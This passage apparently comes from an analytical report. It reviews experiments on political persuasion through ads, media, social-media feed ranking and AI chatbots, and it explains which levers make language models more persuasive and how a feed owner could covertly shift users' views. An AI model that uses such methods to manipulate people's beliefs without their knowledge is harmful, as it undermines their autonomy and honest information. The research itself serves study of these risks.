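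Coppock and colleagues looked for conditions under which advertisements worked better and found hardly any. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to a similar degree, as did people in battleground states and elsewhere. Advertisements attacking a candidate worked about as well as those praising one. These results are evidence against a small average effect hiding large effects on particular kinds of people. A later section covers trials of tailored messages, which also bear on this question.

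Choosing the best advertisements might have a larger effect. The effects on voting intentions had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across the experiments, though the researchers could not rule out that this variation was chance. If the variation was real, an advertisement one standard deviation better than average would have moved voting intentions by 2.7 points, nearly four times the average. Somebody who could test thousands of messages and keep the best would then do considerably better than these averages suggest.

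### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla also ran a trial that is closer to a change of feed than a leaflet is. They recruited regular Fox News viewers who, according to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), watched about 14 hours of the channel a week. Of these viewers, 92% were Republicans. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that in September 2020 the researchers paid 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, while 459 others watched as usual. The paid group averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a week.

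*Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the study as Broockman and Kalla published it in 2025, reports that the viewers learned new facts and their attitudes became more moderate. They became more critical of Donald Trump and other Republican politicians. Broockman described them as still liking Trump but thinking he might have handled the pandemic better. Psychologists who study motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence by whether it suits one's side, would have expected opposing news to leave opinions unchanged or even harden them.

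Broockman and Kalla attribute the change to what they call partisan coverage filtering. Picot explains in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that this means networks choose which facts to report based on whether those facts help their side. Regular Fox viewers had not come across some of what CNN reported.

The trial took place weeks before a presidential election, among voters whose loyalties were about as firm as any, so its effects show that people can still be influenced in a contested setting. One more leaflet or conversation adds almost nothing to what voters already know, but replacing a large part of their news for a month does change what they know. However, the trial measured beliefs and opinions, which people can change without changing their vote. Researchers also had to pay participants to watch, whereas a feed could make a similar substitution among videos that users were going to watch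 anyway.

### Why the effects differ so much

The CNN trial suggests that new information matters more than whether a topic is political. In Burkina Faso, radio stations without the campaign still covered family planning for about 31 hours a year, but more than half of that coverage told women when and where they could get contraception, which most of them already knew. Women who received a radio in areas without the campaign heard more about family planning but knew no more about it. The campaign addressed the fears that were holding women back. In areas with the campaign, 17% of women believed that contraception causes sterility, compared with 26% in areas without it.

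Voters in a general election are more like the women who heard about free contraception weeks. Kalla and Broockman argue that by the last two months of the campaign, voters have heard as much as they want to remember, and most can tell from the party label which candidate they would prefer if they knew more.

Campaigns also have more effect on people who already partly want the outcome. In Burkina Faso the campaign raised contraceptive use from 27% to 33% among women who had wanted to avoid pregnancy but were not using contraception. Among those who were already using it at the start, many of them inconsistently, use rose from 48% to 59%. The campaign had no effect on women who had neither used contraception nor felt a need for it, and it did not change how many children people wanted. Paluck suggests that the drama in Rwanda may similarly have reinforced old ideas, since custom there had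 once celebrated marriage between groups and cooperation among neighbours.

By this reasoning, an owner trying to raise births would need to find people who want a child but are holding back because of a false belief or a fear of disapproval. Stories could do little for people held back by housing costs. The Burkina Faso result comes from a country where about a quarter of women of childbearing age wanted to avoid pregnancy and were not using contraception, so the campaign had a large group to persuade.

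Exposure ranged from one or two advertisements in the trial by Coppock and colleagues to 16 hours of drama in Rwanda and more than 20 hours of CNN in the American trial. Choi, Chen and Guo's 2025 meta-analysis, *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, pooled the results of many studies and found that longer messages influenced behaviour more than short ones. But extra time does not help much when people have already heard the message, as Working America's doorstep conversations showed.

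### Whether stories persuade better than arguments

All three entertainment trials used stories and most of the political messages did not, so the use of stories might explain the gap. *Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (2025) reviews 17 meta-analyses on the persuasive effect of stories, published between 1997 and 2023. One widely used example, *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found correlations of 0.17 to 0.19 between exposure to a story and beliefs, attitudes and intentions consistent with it, equivalent to about 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations. The correlation for behaviour was higher, at 0.23, but it came from only five studies with 978 people in total.

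These effects are probably overestimates. The studies of beliefs, attitudes and intentions averaged about 200 participants each, and a study with 200 people in two equal groups can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. When journals prefer clear results, small studies that happen to overestimate an effect are more likely to be published, which inflates the average. By comparison, the advertising effect of 0.05 points on a five-point scale is probably between 0.03 and 0.05 standard deviations, and that estimate included every experiment.

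Direct comparisons of stories with other messages give mixed results. Choi and colleagues found that stories raised people's sense of risk and their intention to act more than statistics did, and that video strengthened the effect on risk. Other pooled comparisons have found no overall difference between the two. Neuroscience News' *Listening Builds Trust, But Stories Change Minds* describes a study in which personal stories produced a lasting shift in views on immigration, while listening attentively to the other person did not increase persuasion.

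The Rwandan trial is another reason to doubt that the form matters most, since both groups heard a soap opera and only the content differed. Stories may matter mainly because people choose to spend hours with them. In Nigeria the effects were strongest among viewers who felt most involved in the plot. Involvement may make a message more persuasive, or the people who got involved may already have been more interested in the subject.

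### Spillovers, missing studies and decades of viewing

In most of these trials, treated and untreated people could talk to each other, so spillover may have hidden part of the effect. Any votes that participants won over outside the study would also have gone uncounted. The Burkina Faso trial largely avoided this by assigning whole broadcasting areas. Women without a radio used contraception at the same rate in campaign areas as elsewhere, so listeners seem to have had little influence on non-listeners. Paluck found that her participants discussed the drama with people outside the study, but she did not measure whether these conversations changed them.

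Trials also leave out opponents' reactions. When a random half of voters receives a leaflet, a rival campaign can't reply to them because it doesn't know who they are. Kalla and Broockman count this as an advantage because it isolates the effect of the contact. But if the owner of a large service slanted everyone's feed toward one side before an election, the other side could notice and respond, and the net shift would probably be smaller than a trial found.

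Kalla and Broockman learned of at least five campaign experiments that had found no effect and that nobody had written up. Coppock and colleagues made 59 comparisons of candidates' popularity. If journals had published only the statistically significant ones, they note, four would have appeared, three of them showing advertisements that backfired. Readers might then have developed theories to explain why advertisements seemed to fail in May and work in late October.

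Entertainment trials are expensive and rarer than advertising trials, so one unpublished failure would matter more. Glennerster and colleagues chose contraceptive use as their main outcome before they started, which protects against picking the best result afterwards. They also mention an earlier DMI radio campaign on child survival in Burkina Faso, likewise assigned to stations at random, which did not achieve its main aim of reducing child deaths. An owner using the same techniques on a similar audience can therefore succeed with one behaviour and fail with another.

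The longest of these trials lasted two and a half years, and a trial lasting a month or a year could miss an effect that builds up slowly. Outside these trials, children in Italy grew up with Berlusconi's channels, and the effect of Fox News on votes was still growing two decades after its launch.

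## Experiments that changed the feeds of real users

Researchers could randomize a radio campaign with only the cooperation of local stations, but only the company that runs a social media feed can easily change it. Researchers have therefore either worked with the company or paid users to change their settings, leave the service or install software that rearranges posts on their screens. Most of these trials compare the company's existing feed with an alternative over a few weeks or months, and only a few push users in a chosen direction.

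### Facebook and Instagram in chronological order

During the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics run trials on Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed a random group of consenting users the newest posts first instead of the usual ranked feed from late September to late December.

These users spent much less time on both platforms and liked, shared and commented less. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that they spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. But the researchers detected no change in the users' political attitudes, knowledge of the election or turnout.

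Two companion trials had similar results. One removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, and the other cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither measurably changed affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. In all three trials the estimated effect was under 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.03.

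That limit doesn't exclude an effect as large as a year of the national trend, even though the measurements were taken after only about six weeks on average. Affective polarization in the United States grew by about 1.1 s.d. over 40 years, or a little under 0.03 a year. The change in the feed was also diluted, because only about 14% of what people saw on Facebook was political, and users in the chronological group still got posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked.

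Meta was also changing the ranked feed while the trial ran. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to it around the election, to limit false claims of voter fraud. They found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the trial. The researchers were therefore comparing the chronological feed with a ranked feed that showed less untrustworthy news than usual. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said the researchers had not widely discussed these changes, while Meta said it had been forthcoming about them.

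The objection weakens the finding about untrustworthy content more than the one about attitudes. It leaves unknown what effect leaving Facebook's ordinary 2020 ranking would have had, but it gives no reason to think that attitudes would have changed. It also suggests that a platform's owner has a lot of power over what users see, since Meta seems to have cut exposure to one category of news by about a quarter within weeks.

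### Paying people to leave

A user who changes to a chronological feed keeps the same friends and followed pages, so to measure the effect of the whole service, researchers have to get people to stop using it. In the same Meta project, 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users joined a trial that offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The others got $25 for staying off for one week.

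Leaving either platform lowered affective polarization by about 0.03 s.d., which could be due to chance after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. Turnout did not measurably change, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points. People who left Facebook knew less about recent news, by about 0.1 s.d. They also reported fewer net votes for Donald Trump, but the difference did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. About a fifth of the control group reported voting differently from how they had said they would, so some people changed their minds during the campaign.

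People often cite an earlier trial as showing a larger effect. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for a month, and an index of their political polarization fell by 0.16 standard deviations. About half of the fall came from a single question about how often they had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Their feelings towards the two parties did not measurably change, but they spent more time with friends and family.

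Steering could have a larger effect than these results show. Facebook in 2020 carried messages for both parties, and removing all of them may change little because they partly cancel out. If the same number of messages had all favoured one party, the effect could have been larger than that of removing the service.

### Switching the algorithm on

The Meta trials took a ranked feed away from people who had used one for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the opposite change, moving people from a chronological feed to a ranked one. In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed, so the researchers did not need the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and paid each to use one of the two feeds, picked at random, for about seven weeks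 that summer. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had been using the ranked feed beforehand and 24% the chronological one.

The table gives the main results. The first two columns cover people who started on the chronological feed, and the last column gives the effect of switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Moved to ranked feed | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
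|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 pp | −1.6 pp |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 pp | +0.9 pp |
| Called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 pp | −1.0 pp |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 pp | −0.8 pp |
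| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 pp | +0.2 pp |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. Switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

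Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. The ranked feed had fewer posts from news organisations (11% against 27%), but more entertainment posts (52% against 42%) and more posts from political activists (27% against 22%). Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

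### Why switching it off changed nothing

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in the accounts people follow. Users who moved to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists, and no more likely to follow liberal ones. Once people follow an account, they keep seeing its posts whichever feed they use.

The researchers checked this by looking at the chronological feeds of people who had spent the summer on the ranked feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher in these feeds than in those of people who had used the chronological feed throughout. There was no such gap before the trial. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years has probably already followed these accounts and keeps them after returning to chronological order. The same process could explain why Meta's chronological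 feed did not change attitudes, and why leaving Facebook altogether, which cuts people off from the accounts they follow, has sometimes seemed to have political effects.

The positive result comes from a small part of the sample, the 1,206 participants who had started on the chronological feed. Of these, 580 moved to the ranked one. The gap of 5.5 points on the Trump investigations amounts to about 32 people, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 10.2 points. The evidence on followed accounts is thinner, covering 556 people who had started on the chronological feed. The gap of 3.7 points in following conservative accounts amounts to about ten of them.

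These people had also chosen to avoid the ranked feed, which was the default. They were older and better educated than the others and used X more for serious news, but adjusting for these differences did not change the results. Still, people who like to control what they see might react differently to losing that control, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The shift also seems to have happened mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

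The trial does not show that anyone at X set out to make users more conservative. Gauthier and colleagues cite research finding that Twitter's first ranked feed, introduced in 2016 under different owners, already favoured right-wing posts. An algorithm that optimises only for engagement can tilt a feed politically if one side's posts are more engaging. The tilt can also change. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reports on newer research in which Democrats were affected more.

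The difference between switching a ranked feed on and switching it off matters for any forecast. Nearly everyone who uses TikTok already has a ranked feed, as did three-quarters of the people in the X trial, so their current opinions already include any shift it caused. A law requiring chronological feeds would probably not undo that shift. An owner who changed what the ranked feed promotes would expose people to something new, so the result for switching on is the better guide to that case.

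### Random videos on an Indian app

In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra reports the largest published trial, which she ran on the Indian platform whose ranking steps the first section described. The platform showed 2 million users posts drawn at random, while 6 million others kept their personalized feeds. She looked mainly at "toxic" posts, meaning political posts that attacked or threatened India's Muslim minority.

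Over a month, users with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts and spent 35% less time on the platform. Users who had been seeing the most toxic posts saw about half as many as similar users with personalized feeds. But those who had been seeing the fewest saw 13 in the month instead of 10, because a random feed gives everyone the average mixture of posts.

After the change, the heaviest viewers of toxic posts viewed 23% fewer posts of all kinds, and in a survey they reported spending more time on other apps. Users also looked for the toxic content that the feed no longer supplied. They shared 20% fewer toxic posts in total, but were 18% more likely to share one when they saw it. Kalra estimates that a 1% cut in exposure reduces sharing by only 0.16%, and concludes that people's existing tastes drive most of what they do online.

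Political attitudes did not differ between the two groups, and the survey was precise enough to rule out a change of 5 percentage points. That is fairly precise for this research, but two of the three opinion effects in the X trial were about that size. Random posts are also a weak test of persuasion because they don't push people in any particular direction. Kalra's result is good evidence that removing personalization does not make people more moderate within a month, but weak evidence about the effect of a feed aimed at one belief.

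### Moving hostile posts up and down

A trial on X came much closer to steering. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used a browser extension that intercepted each participant's ranked feed and sent it to a language model. The model checked every political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four. This put into practice the extra steering term described in the first section, using the model's labels to estimate each post's effect.

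The trial had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days in the summer of 2024. The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days. For some participants, it then moved flagged posts far down the feed, which cut their exposure to those posts by 91%. For others, it added about 11 flagged posts a day that matched their own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

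People who saw fewer hostile posts rated supporters of the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimated that each change was equal to about three years of the national trend. The margin of error for each result extends almost to zero, but finding opposite effects from opposite changes makes both more credible. Neither change to the feed measurably affected how much people used X, and 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience.

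Eleven extra posts a day is a small increase for people who saw about 158. If an engagement-driven feed can include that many without users noticing or leaving, its owner has room to influence them. But participants rated the other party the day after the trial ended, so the ratings do not show whether the change lasted.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested a similar idea on three platforms for much longer. From September 2024 to February 2025 they changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, using one of five new ranking systems. The first promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and the second also demoted insults and outrage. The third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value, and the fourth replaced them with posts that contradicted stereotypes about the parties.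 The fifth inserted news from 95 credible sources with varied politics.

Across all five systems, affective polarization fell by an average of 0.027 s.d., or about 1.5 degrees. The system that also demoted outrage and the one that added news had the largest effects, each reducing it by a little over 0.04 s.d. The trial did not change support for political violence, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so X's own ranking was not maximizing the time users spent there.

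Stray and colleagues think a platform that adopted such a system for everybody would get a larger effect. Their extension worked only on desktop browsers, whereas most people read social media on phones, and everyone else's feed stayed the same. These are good reasons to think the trial understates the effect. But six months of treatment produced no larger a change than one week of the more concentrated trial on X, so there is no sign that effects of this kind keep growing. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, and three of the ten main outcomes showed a statistically significant effect.

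### Hiding insults

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) studied how users respond when hostile material is removed. They recruited 742 people and used a browser extension to hide toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, without telling participants when the hiding began. The extension hid about 7% of the posts, comments and replies they would have seen, and the average toxicity of what remained was 73% lower than in the control group.

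Time on Facebook fell by 9%, and people spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mostly other social media. A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people suggests why. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6 percentage points more likely to open the comments, apparently out of curiosity, even though they did not always enjoy such posts. A feed that optimises for engagement may therefore favour toxic posts even when people do not enjoy them.

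People whose feeds were less toxic also wrote less toxic posts, with toxicity falling by about 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. This is one of the few changes in behaviour, as opposed to opinion, in any of these trials. Kalra, by contrast, found that users' tastes hardly change, though the two studies measured different acts. Users who share a hostile video may be looking for it, while many rude comments are probably replies to something rude. If so, a feed can reduce quarrels by removing the posts that start them, without changing anyone's character.

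### Short video and the creators people follow

Outside researchers can rearrange a website's feed with a browser extension, but they can't do this to TikTok's phone app. One alternative is to build a copy of the app, as *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) did to study videos by pro-China influencers. People used the copy for four minutes, which is too short to resemble habitual use.

In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) paid people to change whom they followed on real platforms. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who used TikTok, Instagram or YouTube, and encouraged them to follow five creators each from August to December 2024. A program matched the creators to each person's interests. Some participants got creators who mostly discussed politics from a progressive viewpoint. Others got lifestyle creators who each made around ten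 non-partisan videos on subjects such as climate change or public health. A comparison group got creators who avoided politics.

Recommendations alone had only a modest effect on viewing. The main results come from participants who could earn $20 in each of nine quizzes about their creators. They watched 11 to 15 videos by each creator over the five months, or three or four videos a week in all. Just before the election, those with progressive creators of either kind held policy views about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than the comparison group's. People with the mostly political creators were also several percentage points more likely to say they had voted for Kamala Harris. When participants chose which causes should get a donation, liberal causes gained about 10 points over conservative ones. Turnout, protest and other political activity did not increase.

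Part of the gap in views arose because the comparison group moved to the right. The researchers' best explanation is that the quizzes led everyone to use social media about 10% more, at a time when conservative content was doing well there. That would fit the results from X, where more exposure to an ordinary feed also moved some people to the right. The donation result doesn't depend on this shift, because it also holds in a comparison with people who received no encouragement.

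The lifestyle creators are the more relevant case for an owner who wants to steer an entertainment service, because they influenced policy views about as much as the political creators did, with far fewer political videos. Viewers also rated them as more informative and more trustworthy. People who felt closest to their creators changed their views most. Chmel and colleagues argue that real followers, who choose a creator without payment, would feel even closer. But real followers can also scroll past a video, whereas these participants were paid to remember it, so the experiment could have overestimated or underestimated the effect on real followers. Most of the effects were weaker by January.

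Apart from the assigned creators, the political mixture of what participants watched stayed about the same, so following a few accounts did not lead the recommender to supply more of the same politics. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a trial on another video platform where the recommender did respond. A campaign there changed the ranking of at most one in every 400 videos. It raised total use by about 2% and use at night by nearly 15% in the week it ran, and some of the effect on engagement lasted for several weeks because the recommender adapted to what users had done. The campaign changed how much people watched rather than what they believed, but if a recommender can amplify a small push towards more viewing, it might also amplify a small push towards a subject that viewers find absorbing.

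### Feeds that nobody outside a company can test

These trials change the feeds of a few thousand people, or at most one user in a hundred, while the people who make the posts carry on as before. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that such trials miss a second effect, in which creators learn which messages the ranking rewards and gradually change the supply of posts for everyone. If a platform rewarded videos about happy large families for five years, creators would make more of them, and even users whose own feeds didn't favour these videos would see them. An experiment on individuals cannot detect this effect, because its control group is exposed to the same changed supply.

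The companies could run longer and larger trials than any academic can. According to a sealed document described in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026), TikTok kept a safety change from 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, to measure the change's effect on engagement. A company could withhold a political or family theme in the same way and, if it could link its users to outside records, compare the later behaviour of those who saw the theme and those who didn't.

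No published feed experiment has measured births or acts of violence. The closest result is from Stray and colleagues, who found no change in support for violence. Researchers have mostly had to rely on people's own reports of how they voted. Turnout can be checked against official records, and the trials have not detected an effect on it, but an effect large enough to change who wins a close race could still fall within the Meta trial's margin of 1.6 points.

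## Trials of AI persuaders and of messages tailored to the person

The feed trials rearranged posts that other people had written. A language model can write the message itself and answer when the reader objects. Researchers have tested this mainly by paying people to have text conversations about politics, so the results show how far a program can persuade people who have already agreed to talk with it.

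### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or a program. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

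The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved the average rating than the control conversation did. These differences are points on the agreement scale, though the researchers call them percentage points, so a shift of 10 does not mean that 10% of people changed sides.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | None | 4.7 |
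| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues, and a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI models from four companies | A prompt telling them to supply information | 13 to 14 |

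The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Their improvement after coaching was small enough to be due to chance. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human.

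The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a British fundraising firm, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised more than £800,000 for that charity over seven years. Its canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Donating is real behaviour, but it required little sacrifice here because people were giving away money they had only just received. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI's effect on opinions did not predict its effect on actions.

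Earlier trials were less clear. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled them and found too little evidence to say that AI and humans differ in persuasiveness overall. Results varied widely between studies, partly because of the subject and how much back-and-forth the set-up allowed. The newer experiments gave the AI long conversations and a prompt that earlier research had shown to work well, so they are a better guide to what a determined owner could achieve. However, they measured the gains straight after the conversation, and most of the shift in opinions had gone when the researchers asked again months later.

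### Thirty-seven claims in fourteen minutes

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. To test whether length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a version of the AI that wrote about 55 words at a time, after delays averaging 92 seconds. The estimated difference between this version and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7. The unrestricted AI did 4.2 points better than the restricted one.

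Their explanation is claim density, the number of statements in a conversation that a fact-checker could look up, such as a cost or a crime rate. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same) accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. After adjusting for it, the researchers found no measurable advantage for AI over humans. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their enjoyment and their feeling of being understood by only about half as much.

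Making more claims might persuade people because each claim adds a little, or because a long list looks like a strong case. A longer list is also more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader. If this last explanation is right, a program that can make 37 claims has little need to know its reader in advance, because it can try many arguments.

The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation, though. Coaching raised the debaters' total by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, but they still made fewer than five. The slowed AI made 12 and did no better. If going from 12 claims to 37 adds 4.2 points, then on the same logarithmic scale going from five to 12 should add about 3. Each of the debaters' claims must therefore have been more persuasive, perhaps because they chose better ones. The researchers also changed the length and speed of messages together and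 never varied the number of claims separately, so the evidence for an effect of claim density itself is a strong correlation.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Whether participants believed their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to whether it had.

### What makes a model more persuasive

In an earlier and larger set of experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested which changes to a chatbot make it more persuasive (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, *Science*, 2025). They had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 British adults. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

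| Change | Effect before the change (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different later training | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| The same method applied to commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| A prompt to supply facts and evidence, in place of a basic one | 8.3 | 2.3 |
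| Personal information about the reader | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The gain from computing power is a projection from the trend across models. Post-training, which is any adjustment made to a model after its main training on text, increased persuasion by up to 51%, and prompting by up to 27%. Much of this increase again seems to come from the information the models gave. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the most persuasive set-ups usually produced the most claims. They also tended to be less accurate, but telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people were persuaded.

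The reply-choosing method is the closest thing in this research to a steered feed. A model trained on 56,283 conversations predicted how far each reply would shift the reader's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. The predicted shift is the term *d* in the steering formula from the first section, learned here from measured changes in belief. The method gained only 2.3 points with weaker models and 0.6 with strong ones. The stronger models may have written replies too similar for the choice to matter. A feed chooses among videos that differ far more, so a good predictor could be more useful to the feed's owner. The owner would first need tens of thousands of before-and-after measurements of belief.

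The experiments tested three methods of personalization. One put the reader's initial rating, and the reader's own explanation of it, into the prompt. Another fine-tuned the model on conversations labelled with the reader's opinions and nine facts such as age, gender and party. The third gave the same information to the model that chose the replies. Pooled across methods, personalization added 0.43 percentage points (plausible range 0.22 to 0.64), or about 5% on top of an effect of 8.5 points. No single method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The sample was large enough to show that this small gain is real.

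The best overall combination had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, against 9.4 for the average set-up. Among people who disagreed at the start, the best combination's estimated effect was 26.1 points.

The figure of 0.43 may understate what fitting a message to a person can do, because even a chatbot with no profile of its reader responds to what the reader types. In the same experiments, a conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, a lead of 2.9 to 3.6 points. If all of that lead came from responding to the individual, conversation would be a much better form of tailoring than a demographic profile, but a nine-minute conversation also has room for many more claims than a 200-word message.

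### How to tell a tailored message from a better one

Many trials that report large gains from personalization compare the tailored message with a poor alternative. The gain that belongs to personalization is

G = (average effect when each person gets the message that works best on them) − (average effect when everyone gets the best single message)

G is zero whenever the same message works best on everybody, even if some people are much easier to persuade than others.

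*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports three trials that matched Facebook advertisements to users' personalities. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers used a database that paired users' "likes" with their scores on a personality questionnaire. For example, people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverts, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverts. In the first trial, advertisements for a beauty retailer reached 3.1 million women, and 390 of them bought something. Those who saw the advertisement that matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those who saw the mismatched one.

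The trial's own figures, converted to purchases per 100,000 women reached, give a different impression:

| | Introverted audience | Extraverted audience | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement written for introverts | 15.9 | 11.4 | 13.6 |
| Advertisement written for extraverts | 8.1 | 14.4 | 11.3 |

Showing each audience its own advertisement gives an average of 15.1 purchases per 100,000 women. The figure of 1.54 comes from comparing this with the 9.8 purchases from deliberately mismatching them, which no advertiser would do. The realistic alternative is to show everyone the advertisement for introverts, which gives 13.6. Personalization gained 11% over that, or about 1.5 purchases per 100,000 women, and a difference that small could be chance.

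In the second trial, for a crossword app, matching the advertisement to personality made people 1.31 times as likely to install the app. One advertisement was written for people who like novelty and another for people who prefer the familiar. The second did better with people who prefer the familiar, at 0.96% against 0.41%, and slightly better with people who like novelty, at 0.54% against 0.48%. An advertiser would therefore have done best by showing the second advertisement to everyone. The third trial, for a puzzle game, compared a tailored advertisement with the company's usual one but showed both to a single, mostly introverted audience. The tailored advertisement's 15% gain in installations could therefore have come from its being a better advertisement in general, although Matz and colleagues report further analysis suggesting that this was not the only reason.

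### The delivery algorithm

The way Facebook places advertisements creates another problem with the numbers. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) explains that platforms use an advertisement's content to choose which users see it, even in what looks like a randomized test. An advertiser may pick an audience of a million women, but the platform decides which of them see each advertisement. The two groups are therefore not alike, and a difference in purchases reflects both the advertisement and the platform's choice of viewers.

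In the 2017 crossword trial, one advertisement reached 18,210 people in the conventional audience and the other reached only 8,926. In the 2017 beauty trial, matched and mismatched advertisements drew clicks at the same rate, but 4.6% of the people who clicked a matched advertisement then bought something on the retailer's website, compared with 3.0% of those who clicked a mismatched one. Matching may have persuaded people more deeply, or it may have brought in people who were more likely to buy anyway. The trials can't separate these explanations because every group saw an advertisement.

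An algorithm that finds people who were going to buy, vote or have a baby anyway will show excellent results without having changed their behaviour. The owner of a feed might not care whether it influenced people or selected them, since a feed also chooses its viewers, but the difference matters a great deal for a forecast.

### Microtargeting against the best single advertisement

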